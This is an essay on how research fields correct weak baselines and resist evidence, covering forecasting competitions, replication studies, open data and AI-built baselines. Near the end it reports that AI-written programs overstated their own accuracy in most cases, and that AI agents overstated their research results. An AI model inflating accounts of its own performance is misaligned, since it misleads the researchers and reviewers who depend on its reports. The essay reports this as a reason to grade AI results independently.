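People who check published results also get little credit. In the behavioural sciences, according to *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting*, researchers rarely repeat earlier studies, although doing so is a major way of finding errors. Checking a machine learning result can take as much work as producing it, especially when the original code is missing, and the checker has no new method for others to cite. Specialists in numerical methods are the best qualified to check results on equation solvers, but McGreivy and Hakim note that their field pays more attention to the theoretical properties of algorithms than to speed tests.

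Some researchers know about problems in their own work but don't publish them. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* contains 13 statements in which psychologists describe how they lost confidence in one of their own findings. A survey across disciplines suggested that such doubts are common but rarely become public.

### Do people overlook simpler solutions?

Researchers may also fail to think of the simple method. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), by Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse and colleagues, reports eight experiments on how people improve things. In one task, people had to make a pattern of coloured squares symmetrical. Of the 94 participants, 73 added squares, 18 removed some, and three rearranged them, according to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*.

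In another task, a platform in a Lego structure rested on a single block at one corner, and participants had to make it stable. They could add supports, or remove the block and let the platform sit flat on the layer below. Adams said in the University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving* that about 60 percent of the people who got no hint failed to remove it. People were more likely to find the subtractive solution when the instructions reminded them that they could take things away, and less likely when they were distracted. This suggests they had not thought of subtraction, since a reminder would matter less to people who had considered it and decided against it.

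Other researchers have had mixed results. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) repeated the Lego and pattern tasks with 58 adults in Sweden and the United States. On the neutral patterns, adults added and subtracted about equally often. In the Lego task, they favoured addition only if the researchers counted people who had both added and removed blocks. Swedes subtracted more often than Americans.

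A larger preregistered study, *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026), supports the original finding. It tested more than 1,300 people on patterns and on editing summaries. People preferred addition overall, but less so when subtraction took fewer steps. The preference for addition was even stronger in the language models GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

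Ganguly and Menzies conjecture that this bias explains why software researchers so seldom try simpler methods, though building with Lego is very different from doing research. It could explain why nobody thought to replace a Transformer with a single linear layer until Zeng and colleagues did, but not why researchers would include the right baseline and then run it on too fine a grid.

### Green and Armstrong's review

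Green and Armstrong reviewed 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex forecasting methods. The simple method was at least as accurate in 81 comparisons, or 84 percent. In the 25 papers with usable numbers, the complex methods had errors 27 percent larger on average. This gap ranged from 24 to 28 percent across judgement, extrapolation from past values, causal models and combinations of forecasts.

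They offered three explanations of why complex methods remain popular, all based on incentives:

1. Researchers gain from publishing in highly ranked journals, which favour complexity.
2. Forecasters can use a complex method to produce whatever forecast supports a client's plans.
3. Clients may find a method reassuring because they can't understand it.

Most of Green and Armstrong's evidence concerns readers' impressions. In a 1980 experiment, Armstrong gave simple and complex versions of papers with the same content to academics, who rated the complex versions' authors more highly. Kimmo Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two papers, one of which included a meaningless equation from an unrelated paper. They tended to rate that abstract higher in quality. However, people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not, so the experiment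 is poor evidence about the reviewers of machine learning papers. Green and Armstrong support the second explanation only by saying that such forecasts are fairly easy to produce.

The 27 percent probably overstates the cost of complexity. For the first M-competition, Green and Armstrong compared two simple methods with 16 more complex ones and found that the simple methods reduced the error by 34 percent on average. But a forecaster would choose one of the better complex methods, and the best of them had about the same accuracy as simple smoothing. For the third competition, the same kind of comparison gave a difference of nearly 1 percent.

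Green and Armstrong defined simplicity broadly. They counted combinations of several methods and models with many variables as simple, and this definition excluded most of the contrary evidence that forecasters sent them. They did the ratings themselves, and two researchers disputed how the review had treated their paper on neural networks. Green and Armstrong called their own estimates crude and posted their ratings online, along with the two researchers' conclusions. Armstrong had argued for simple methods for more than thirty years, which gave him a stake in the result.

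The review appeared in 2015, before complex methods won the M4 and M5 competitions. Its account of incentives may still be right, because researchers favoured complex methods for decades before those methods had a good record.

### Clinicians and statistical prediction

Psychologists had a similar dispute a generation before the forecasters. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained professionals with simple statistical formulas at predicting such things as whether a prisoner would break parole or how well a student would do at university. In all but one study, the formula did as well or better. In one study, a formula using only a student's school rank and aptitude test score predicted grades about as well as counsellors who had also interviewed the student.

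In 1996 Meehl and William Grove reviewed 136 studies that compared a formula's predictions with those of professionals. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the professionals were better in eight. Yet most clinicians kept relying on their own judgement.

In 1986, Meehl listed possible reasons why clinicians resisted using formulas. He suggested that some did not know the research, and that others feared for their jobs or had built their self-image on skill in judging people. Some were attached to a theory of personality that a formula ignored, and some felt that it was dehumanising or unethical to treat a patient as a number. Meehl had a stake in the dispute, and listing his opponents' motives does not show that those motives caused the resistance.

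The clinicians had one good argument, which Meehl himself illustrated. A formula may predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict better. David Pack made a similar case for forecasters who know a few important series well. But people see such exceptions too often. When researchers let clinicians overrule a formula, the clinicians usually did worse than the formula alone.

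People can therefore resist simple methods even when the statistics are easy and the evidence is plentiful. Green and Armstrong report that Robin Hogarth described four developments in forecasting in which senior academics resisted overwhelming evidence in favour of simple methods. But clinicians have more to lose than statisticians, because a formula that replaces clinical judgement takes over part of their daily work, while a theorist can go on proving theorems about ARIMA models whichever method wins a forecasting competition.

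### Citations after a failed replication

Large projects to repeat published experiments let researchers study how scientists treat a finding after it fails to replicate. In one such project in psychology, 97 percent of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 39 percent of the repeats did, according to *Pandora's Box*. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They modelled how citations normally rise and fall as a paper ages, then estimated how the pattern changed after the failure. Average yearly citations fell 14 percent, from a predicted 24.1 to 20.8, and the decline grew over time.

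Four smaller studies had found mixed results. Two found that papers were cited a little less after a failed replication and a little more after a successful one, but neither effect was statistically significant. A third followed five papers and found small declines in favourable citations. The fourth found that papers that failed to replicate received more citations than the others both before and after the failed replication, and that only 12 percent of the later citations mentioned the failure.

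The 14 percent estimate is the best of these because it comes from the largest sample and compares each paper with its own past. Psychologists were growing more sceptical of older findings in general during those years, which may explain part of the decline. Some of the remaining citations were critical, so favourable citations probably fell by more than 14 percent.

When a finding keeps most of its citations after a failed replication, this does not necessarily mean that correction failed, because the replication may itself be wrong. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* describes several failed replications that turned out to be invalid, each because the original authors found a problem in the data. According to the paper, these discoveries did not change the official record of which studies had failed to replicate.

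Weak baselines are harder to correct than experiments that fail to replicate, where the reported effect itself is in doubt. With a weak baseline, the new method's score may be accurate, and other researchers may reproduce it exactly. The paper loses only its claim that the method is better, and people can keep citing it for the method.

### What happens when leading scientists die

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die". Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died while still active, half of them after a long illness and most of the others suddenly. They mapped the small subfields in which each had worked, using a program that matches papers by wording and keywords, and compared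 them with similar subfields whose leading figure had survived.

After a star researcher died, the star's collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more. The newcomers' output kept growing for years and had made up for the collaborators' decline by the fifth. The number of newcomers' papers among the most cited 1 percent of all papers rose even more, by about 38 percent. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different literature and seldom built on the star's work.

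Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants and journals to keep rivals out. Entry was also weaker where a star's former collaborators controlled funding or publication, or where the subfield was especially close-knit.

These results don't show that old scientists reject new ideas. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists accept a revolutionary theory more slowly than novices. They also warn against applying their findings to fields structured differently from the life sciences.

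The forecasters founded their own institute and journals instead of competing for space in the statisticians' journals or waiting for leading statisticians to die. This avoided the deterrent that Azoulay and colleagues describe, but it also let theorists go on working without reading the forecasters' work.

### Kuhn's picture or ordinary caution?

Makridakis drew on the historian Thomas Kuhn to explain why statisticians had resisted his findings. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. When a result doesn't fit, they usually blame the researcher and keep the paradigm. They give it up only after such results have built up into a crisis and a rival paradigm is available, and some scientists never do.

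The 1979 discussion fits this description well. Chatfield blamed Makridakis and Hibon's lack of skill. Makridakis recalled that the journal that had rejected their first version named no fault in the method. The later neglect by theorists also resembles Kuhn's picture of groups that no longer discuss the same questions.

But a careful statistician with no attachment to a paradigm should have doubted Makridakis and Hibon's 1979 result too. Two people had produced it, one of them had run every method, and Newbold and Granger had found the opposite five years earlier. Suppose the statistician was 90 percent sure beforehand that Box-Jenkins forecast better than simple smoothing, and that a result like this was five times as likely if it did not. The odds in favour of Box-Jenkins would fall from 9:1 to 9:5, leaving the statistician still 64 percent sure. A second independent result of the same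 strength would reduce this to 26 percent, and a third to 7 percent. The early competitions were not fully independent, since Makridakis organised them all, so a reasonable person might have changed their mind more slowly.

Critics in 1979 could therefore have been disbelieving out of either caution or loyalty to a paradigm, and only what happened afterwards can show which. Cautious people ask for specific tests and change their minds when they see the results. Several critics did much of this. They asked for expert entrants, results by type of series and information about the companies, and later competitions provided all three. Chatfield later co-wrote the report on M2.

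Forecasters did not replace one paradigm with another. The Box-Jenkins method competed well after a change to one step, and statisticians absorbed exponential smoothing by giving it the kind of model they already used. When complex methods began to win in 2018, forecasters accepted this within a couple of years.

Ordinary caution explains the behavior of the critics who took part in the forecasting debate better than Kuhn's account does. It does not explain the theorists who, as Fildes and Makridakis found in 1995, were still ignoring the evidence after two competitions and several independent studies had produced similar results. Some of these theorists may have been defending a paradigm, but many probably had aims other than forecasting.

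## Which habits help the evidence prevail?

A research community can make it easy to run the tests that cautious critics ask for, and hard to dismiss the results. There is at least some evidence that six habits help with this. The evidence comes from individual cases rather than randomized trials, and researchers who adopt a good habit may already have been more open to correction.

### Competitions with hidden answers and open entry

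In his 2017 essay *50 Years of Data Science*, the statistician David Donoho described the common task framework, a name he took from the linguist Mark Liberman. Competitors train their methods on public data to predict the same thing, and a referee scores their predictions on test data they can't see. This prevents them from tuning their methods to the test answers. If the referee also fixes the error measure in advance, they can't pick a flattering one afterwards. In Liberman's experience with such tasks in speech and language research, error rates fell by a steady percentage each year, towards a limit that depended on the task and the data.

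The first M-competition worked in much this way. This time an expert ran Box-Jenkins, which answered the complaint that Makridakis had run it badly. The 1983 commentators did not attack his competence, but this is weak evidence, since the editors, Armstrong and Edward Lusk, had tried to keep personal attacks out of the exchange. Carbone, a participant, offered a better reason to credit the design. He had also entered a 1978 contest, where he had seen the trouble that an opinionated evaluation causes. In the M-competition he saw no bitter quarrels, although everyone wanted to win. He attributed this to a division of labour in which participants supplied forecasts and Makridakis reported the scores without comment.

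The best evidence for open competitions comes from forecasting. Makridakis organised the M4 and M5 competitions after decades of arguing for simple methods. Neural networks and gradient-boosted trees won them, and forecasters accepted the reversal within a couple of years. Anyone who thought that earlier studies had used neural networks badly could enter a better network.

Entry used to be more restricted. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021), in *The future of forecasting competitions*, recall that the first competition had seven participants, all people Makridakis knew and had invited by telephone or post. The two tracks of M5 attracted 8,229 people from 101 countries and offered $100,000 in prizes. Critics the organiser doesn't know can now take part, which matters if the organiser has a side in the dispute.

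Competitions most often fail because their data are too narrow. Makridakis and colleagues distinguish generic competitions, which mix many kinds of series, from specific ones such as M5, which reproduce the conditions of one real business. The results of a specific competition are more useful to that business but apply less well to others. The researchers point out that results from ten American stores in 2016 need not apply to a Chinese grocer in the same year, or to another American grocer in 2021. The winner of a generic competition, however, has the best average over all the data but may do poorly on the kind a particular user has.

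Makridakis and colleagues therefore propose a forecasting "athlon", a set of contests on different problems with a winner for each and an overall winner. Holding several contests would also reduce the role of luck. Suppose one forecaster's true average error is 1 point lower than a rival's, and the gap in any single contest varies by luck with a standard deviation of 2 points. The better forecaster wins a single contest 69 percent of the time, but has the lower average error over nine independent contests 93 percent of the time.

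Competitors can also fit their methods to the benchmark. Hiding the answers prevents this during the contest, but organisers usually publish them afterwards, and later researchers can tune their methods to the published data. Regular new competitions with updated benchmarks limit this problem. A live competition, in which people forecast values that don't exist yet, also rules out leaks, though everyone has to wait for the results.

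A third problem is that a competition shows which method won but not why. In 2001 Armstrong complained that each entry combined many procedures, such as seasonal adjustment and trend estimation, so nobody could tell which of them had helped. He suggested starting from one good basic model and changing a single procedure at a time on the same data, as Makridakis and Hibon had done in 1997. He expected this to cost much less than a large contest. Armstrong also thought that the M2 forecasters, who could ask companies about their data, had not used this knowledge of the business, perhaps because they had no systematic way to do so. If he was right, M2 was a poor test of whether knowing a business helps.

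Makridakis and colleagues recommend that organisers write down their hypotheses before the contest starts. Otherwise they may notice a pattern in the results and present it as something they had expected.

### Open data and code

The dispute over Box-Jenkins included a comparison between shared and unshared data. Newbold and Granger found in 1974 that Box-Jenkins forecast best, and Makridakis later found the opposite. In the 1983 exchange, Geurts suggested that Newbold and Granger might have used an inferior version of exponential smoothing, or that their 106 series might have suited ARIMA models. Anyone with the series could have checked the exponential smoothing explanation in about an afternoon by running a standard program on them.

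Makridakis wrote that he had been unable to get copies, though he offered to accept any conditions, including letting a third party run the program. The editors added that Chatfield had reported other problems in replicating the 1974 study. Only Makridakis's side is on record here, and some of the series were sales figures that companies may have wanted to keep private. Nobody could find out why two well-known studies disagreed.

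The organisers of the first M-competition sent its 1001 series to anyone who asked, and by 2001 the series were online. Carbone and Andersen used the competition's data and models to answer the objection about a single starting date. Makridakis and Hibon used the series again to find the fault in Box-Jenkins, and Hyndman and Koehler used them to test their statistical framework for exponential smoothing. Hyndman and colleagues later put the series from the first and third competitions into a package for the statistical language R, so that researchers can load them with one command. Armstrong wrote in 2001 that replications and extensions had supported the original findings. He contrasted this with management science in general, where researchers seldom published replications and few of them supported the original result.

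Companies and researchers don't always share their methods or code, though. The organisers of M3 let software companies enter without disclosing their methods. Armstrong thought this reasonable and gave the companies credit for competing at all. But Forecast Pro was one of the two most accurate entries, and nobody outside the company could tell which of its procedures made it accurate. In machine learning, researchers now often share the code for their new model but not for the baselines, where the weakness usually is.

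Researchers who share their code and data are also more likely to have their results overturned, because critics can check them. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could rerun only seven of the 18 neural recommenders they found, so they could not test the other 11. Ellington and colleagues, who built new baselines for 36 published studies, could include only studies with public data. This gives researchers a reason not to share, which journals and conferences can remove by requiring everyone to do so.

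### Criticism printed beside the paper

The editors of the *Journal of Forecasting* borrowed the format for their commentaries on the 1982 competition from *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints comments from other experts with its main articles. Armstrong and Lusk sought advice on whom to ask, to get a range of opinions, and invited 14 outside experts. Eight agreed and seven finished. They came from seven different organisations, and three were practitioners. Several of the journal's editors had participated in the competition, and they took no part in decisions about the exchange.

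The commentators had about five months to write. Armstrong and Lusk asked for changes, sometimes more than once, and then showed the commentators one another's papers so that they could revise again. The participants in the competition wrote separate replies, so they did not have to agree with their co-authors. Everyone then saw the edited versions and could ask for clarifications. The editors shortened every contribution, though most of the writers wanted much more space, and the exchange still filled 53 pages, ten more than the paper it discussed.

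The journal gained a lot from this effort, including Fildes's concession about mean squared error and Carbone's test with many starting dates. Gardner also found errors in the printed formulas for one smoothing method, although the organisers had used the correct formulas in their calculations.

The format also let people criticise the study without dismissing it. Armstrong and Lusk, who edited the debate, asked the commentators to fill in the journal's referee form anonymously. Five did, and the two editors added their own ratings. Five of the seven raters called the paper extremely important to researchers, and four called it extremely important to practitioners. These figures probably make the reception look a little warmer than it was, because they include the editors who had arranged the debate and leave out the two commentators who did not return the form.

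One exchange in one journal is weak evidence, and the comments the Royal Statistical Society printed in 1974 and 1979 had less visible effect. The 1983 exchange may have had a more visible effect because the organisers had designed the competition to answer some of the earlier objections and because critics could get the data.

Printed criticism fails when the people who most need it read other journals. The time series theorists mostly did not follow the *Journal of Forecasting*, so they could go on as before. It also depends on who chooses the commentators. Armstrong, who chose them in this case, was already known for favouring simple methods. His list included strong defenders of Box-Jenkins, but a less scrupulous editor could have picked weaker ones. Finally, a field that publishes thousands of papers a year has time for months of organised debate on only a few, and the editors have to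 guess which ones will matter.

### Required baselines and equal tuning

Referees can prevent many weak comparisons if they insist on a few rules before publication. The most detailed recent set comes from COSEAL, a network of researchers who study algorithms that choose or tune other algorithms. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every study include a simple, well-known baseline and give every method the same tuning budget. It also advises researchers to choose test problems that suit the research question instead of problems on which their own method does well.

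Eimer and colleagues warn against starting with the hypothesis "our method is better". "Better" can mean almost anything, so researchers can nearly always find a sense in which the hypothesis is true. They instead want authors to specify where, how and why the method should work, which also tells readers what result would count against the claim.

For most studies they recommend a random baseline as well. In tuning, this is random search, which tries settings at random and keeps the best. They suggest running it with the same resources as the new method, then with two, four or ten times as many. An example shows why this is useful. Suppose a new tuning method finds a setting among the best 5 percent in 85 percent of runs, using 20 trials per run. The chance that random search finds one in n trials is

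1 − 0.95ⁿ

Random search reaches 64 percent with 20 trials, so the new method looks much better. With 40 trials random search reaches 87 percent, so the new method is worth slightly less than a doubling of the computing budget. A user with spare computers may prefer random search, which is simpler and easy to run on many machines at once.

An equal tuning budget can mean testing the same number of settings for each method or spending the same computing time on each, and the choice can decide the result. In Shehzad and colleagues' comparison, equal time would have allowed more than 660 settings of nearest neighbours to be tested for each setting of KGIN, a slow recommender. Testing equal numbers of settings is better for finding out how accurate the methods can be, while equal time is more useful to a company that has to pay for the computing.

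A high score can come from an easy task, so it helps to report scores relative to a naive method. In one study that Ellington and colleagues examined, a deep learning model predicted how chemicals change the activity of genes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the measurements, but a trivial rule with nothing fitted to the data reached 0.86. A reader who sees only the first number will overestimate what the model learned. In forecasting, MASE helps readers avoid the same mistake by measuring error relative to a naive method.

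Most of the evidence that these rules help is indirect. Re-evaluation studies, such as those in recommender systems, have repeatedly shown that properly tuning a baseline changes the result. They show that equal tuning matters, but not that a written rule makes researchers do it. Long-range forecasting offers some support, since its shared benchmarks were enough to make DLinear a common baseline without any formal rule.

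Ritzert found another hint in graph learning, where papers less often reported outdated baseline scores on the Open Graph Benchmark. Its maintainers keep a public list of the best results, so authors and referees can quickly look up a good score. But he also saw lower rates of outdated scores on a second, fairly new benchmark, so part of the difference may come from age, since researchers have had more time to improve scores on older data sets. Researchers who choose a well-maintained benchmark may also be more careful in general.

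Authors can follow rules like these and still test a baseline unfairly. A study can include a simple baseline and give it the same number of trials as the complex method, but search a range of settings that contains no good ones. Someone who knows the baseline has to check the range. Eimer and colleagues do not want their advice to become a rule book, and encourage researchers to depart from it when they have a good reason.

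### Places to publish refutations

A researcher who finds a weak baseline in a published machine learning paper has few places to report it. Most research in the field appears at conferences, and the large conferences, unlike journals, have no editors who can attach a correction or withdraw a paper. In a 2025 position paper, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proposed that the main conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track.

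Two of their examples concern baselines. In 2022, a prize-winning paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning reported that a way of condensing training data also protected the privacy of the people in it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied in a paper that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that a standard method did better. In the other example, a researcher found that the inventors of a new training algorithm had tuned the standard algorithm badly before comparing the two. He said publicly that the research community would not value a paper about this, so he documented it only on Twitter.

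Even a reviewed critique may reach few readers. A well-known 2019 paper argued that the tiny image changes that fool classifiers exploit real patterns in the data. A reply in the online journal *Distill* argued that they can also be plain faults in the network. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the reply has 2 percent as many citations as the original. Citations don't measure how many readers know about the criticism, because people cite a paper for many purposes and have less reason to cite a comment on it. But the gap is so large that most people who use the paper have probably not read the reply.

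Schaeffer and colleagues want a track inside the main conferences because of the prestige, and because the organisers could link each critique to the paper it criticises. Reviewers would judge whether a submission is correct, whether it concerns a central claim, and how influential the original paper is. The original authors would have a role in the review. They discuss three objections:

1. Researchers can already publish important critiques in the main programme. One critique of reinforcement learning research, which covered more than 16 prominent publications, even won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers have a harder time in review, because many reviewers don't care about the work under criticism and a few are connected with it.
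2. A special track would attract nit-picking and feuds between research groups. They would rely on strict criteria and a right of reply.
3. The refutations might be wrong. In one recent case, researchers reported that a defence against attacks on image classifiers didn't work, then found mistakes in their own experiments and revised the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest several rounds of discussion between critics, reviewers and the original authors.

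The third objection seems the most serious. A false refutation in a prestigious venue could do more harm than a false post on social media, and reviewers who missed the error in the original paper may also miss one in the critique. But critics have the advantage of time, since they can spend a year on one paper while a conference reviewer has a few weeks to read several.

Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in the 2025 position paper track at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They say they had to rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience because there is little peer-reviewed research on what happens to critiques after publication.

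No major conference appears to have opened a track under that name by late 2026, but NeurIPS has moved in that direction. Its *MLRC 2026* (2026) announces that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which people try to reproduce published results, is now an official track. Joelle Pineau started the challenge in 2018 as a small community experiment. NeurIPS also renamed its track for data sets and benchmarks, which now invites research on evaluation itself, including what researchers measure and under what assumptions. NeurIPS (2026) also invited 88 journal papers to its conference, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that welcomes reproducibility studies, but it is unclear how many of the 64 are such studies.

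These changes don't fully cover weak baselines, because reproducing a paper exactly also reproduces the poor score of a badly tuned baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the word "refutations" partly to include papers whose results are reproducible but whose conclusions are misleading. The evaluation track probably suits a re-evaluation study better. It is too early to say whether any of this will change what researchers do. The nearest precedent, the recommender researchers' reproducibility track, opened in 2020 and grew quickly, but new papers in that field still often lack strong simple baselines.

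### Baselines built by AI

Building a strong baseline takes time and some knowledge of the task, and reviewers rarely have enough of either. Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could build one. They took 36 prediction tasks, including how strongly drugs bind to proteins and when nerve cells fire, from papers published between 2024 and 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each paper had proposed a deep learning method.

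For each task, Claude Opus 5 wrote one program to make the predictions. The program could run for 30 minutes on four ordinary processors, with no internet access and no pretrained models. A separate program, out of the model's reach, then compared the predictions with the hidden answers. Ellington and colleagues repeated this five times per task and took the median of the valid results. They measured each result by

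simple baseline strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) ÷ (deep model's score − trivial score)

The trivial score comes from a constant guess or a fixed rule, such as always predicting the most common class. In one task, the deep learning model predicted which parts of a protein change shape with an AUC of 0.66, where guessing gets 0.5. A baseline with an AUC of 0.62 would have a strength of 0.12 ÷ 0.16, or 75 percent. A baseline that equalled the published model would have a strength of 100 percent.

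The median strength over the 36 tasks was 95.5 percent and the mean was 85.7 percent. The baseline matched or beat the deep learning model on 12 tasks. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions, mostly because of ordinary programming errors. Counting these attempts as zero lowers the mean to 79.6 percent and leaves the median unchanged.

Some of these baselines are simple only in a loose sense. The instructions asked for a reasonable model rather than a simple one, and Ellington and colleagues relied on the time limit and modest hardware to keep the programs small. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. Many would not count as simple under a definition that requires users to be able to explain the method. The results show that a quick model that needs little computing power often does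 nearly as well as the published one, which is still a problem for a paper whose main claim is accuracy.

In at least 23 of the 36 tasks, the documents the model read also included the published result, which gave it a score to aim for. The published result did not reveal the test answers, and with only one program per attempt, the model had little chance to keep adjusting until it reached that score. A second experiment, in which the model did not read those documents, gives some reassurance. Four of its nine tasks were also among the 36, and the results matched on three of them. On the fourth, predicting finger forces from muscle signals, the baseline's strength fell from 101 to 15 percent without the documents' instruction to fit a separate model for each person and direction of movement.

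The same experiment helps show whether the model simply remembered the published studies. The median strength was 88 percent with the full paper and all the training data, 82 percent without any text from the paper, and 17 percent with the abstract but no training data. The model was therefore learning mostly from the data, although it may have remembered which kinds of method work on such problems.

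Ellington and colleagues compared the baselines with published scores instead of rerunning the deep learning models. For 13 tasks, they compared a result on one split of the data with a single published number for several splits, so small differences in either direction mean little. They also warn that the measure depends on the choice of trivial predictor. In the task on chemicals and genes, the trivial rule's correlation of 0.86 counts as zero strength. If zero strength had meant no correlation, the same rule would have had a strength of 89 percent.

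A low strength is also hard to interpret. The median was below 50 percent on six tasks, and on all six at least one attempt had failed. The deep learning models may have been much better there, or the AI may have written a poor baseline. A strong AI-built baseline can therefore cast doubt on a paper's claim, but beating an AI-built baseline does little by itself to support the claim.

AI systems' results also need independent checking as much as people's do. The programs estimated their own accuracy on data held out from the training examples. In 102 of 153 cases the estimate was higher than the score on the hidden answers, and the two were only loosely related. The research group Epoch AI likewise reported in October 2026 that AI agents had overstated their own research results. Ellington and colleagues avoided this problem by grading the predictions themselves. A reviewer who asks an AI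 system for a baseline should do the same instead of accepting the system's own account of how well it did.

Nobody has yet tested whether these baselines change what reviewers accept or what authors submit. They might do harm if authors settled for an adequate machine-supplied baseline instead of looking for a stronger one.

### How strong the evidence is for each habit

The table ranks the habits by how strong the evidence is that they help a field accept a correct result, not by how useful they might become.

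| Rank | Habit | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Competitions with hidden answers | Forecasters accepted results in both directions, for simple methods and later for complex ones | Fairly strong, but mostly from one field |
| 2 | Open data and code | Researchers settled disputes about the M-competition series and could not settle the one about Newbold and Granger's | Fairly strong for making checks possible |
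| 3 | Required baselines and equal tuning | Quick use of DLinear, fewer outdated scores on a benchmark with a public list | Suggestive |
| 4 | Criticism printed beside the paper | The 1983 exchange led to new tests and a concession | Suggestive, one good case |
| 5 | Baselines built by AI | Strong results on 36 tasks | Good that AI can build them, none yet that they change a field |
| 6 | Places to publish refutations | Anecdotes, and a recommender track with limited effect | Weak |

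Competitions rank first here and open data a close second, though the order depends on the purpose. Open data lets anyone check a result at any time, but a critic can still say that the checker used the method badly. Competitions rank higher because critics can enter and run the method themselves. Competition results stay useful for longer when the organisers also publish the data.

Refutation tracks rank low as much because they are new as because of any known failure. AI-built baselines could move up the ranking quickly because a conference could test them. It could give them to the reviewers of a random half of its submissions, then compare the decisions and revised papers with those from the other half.
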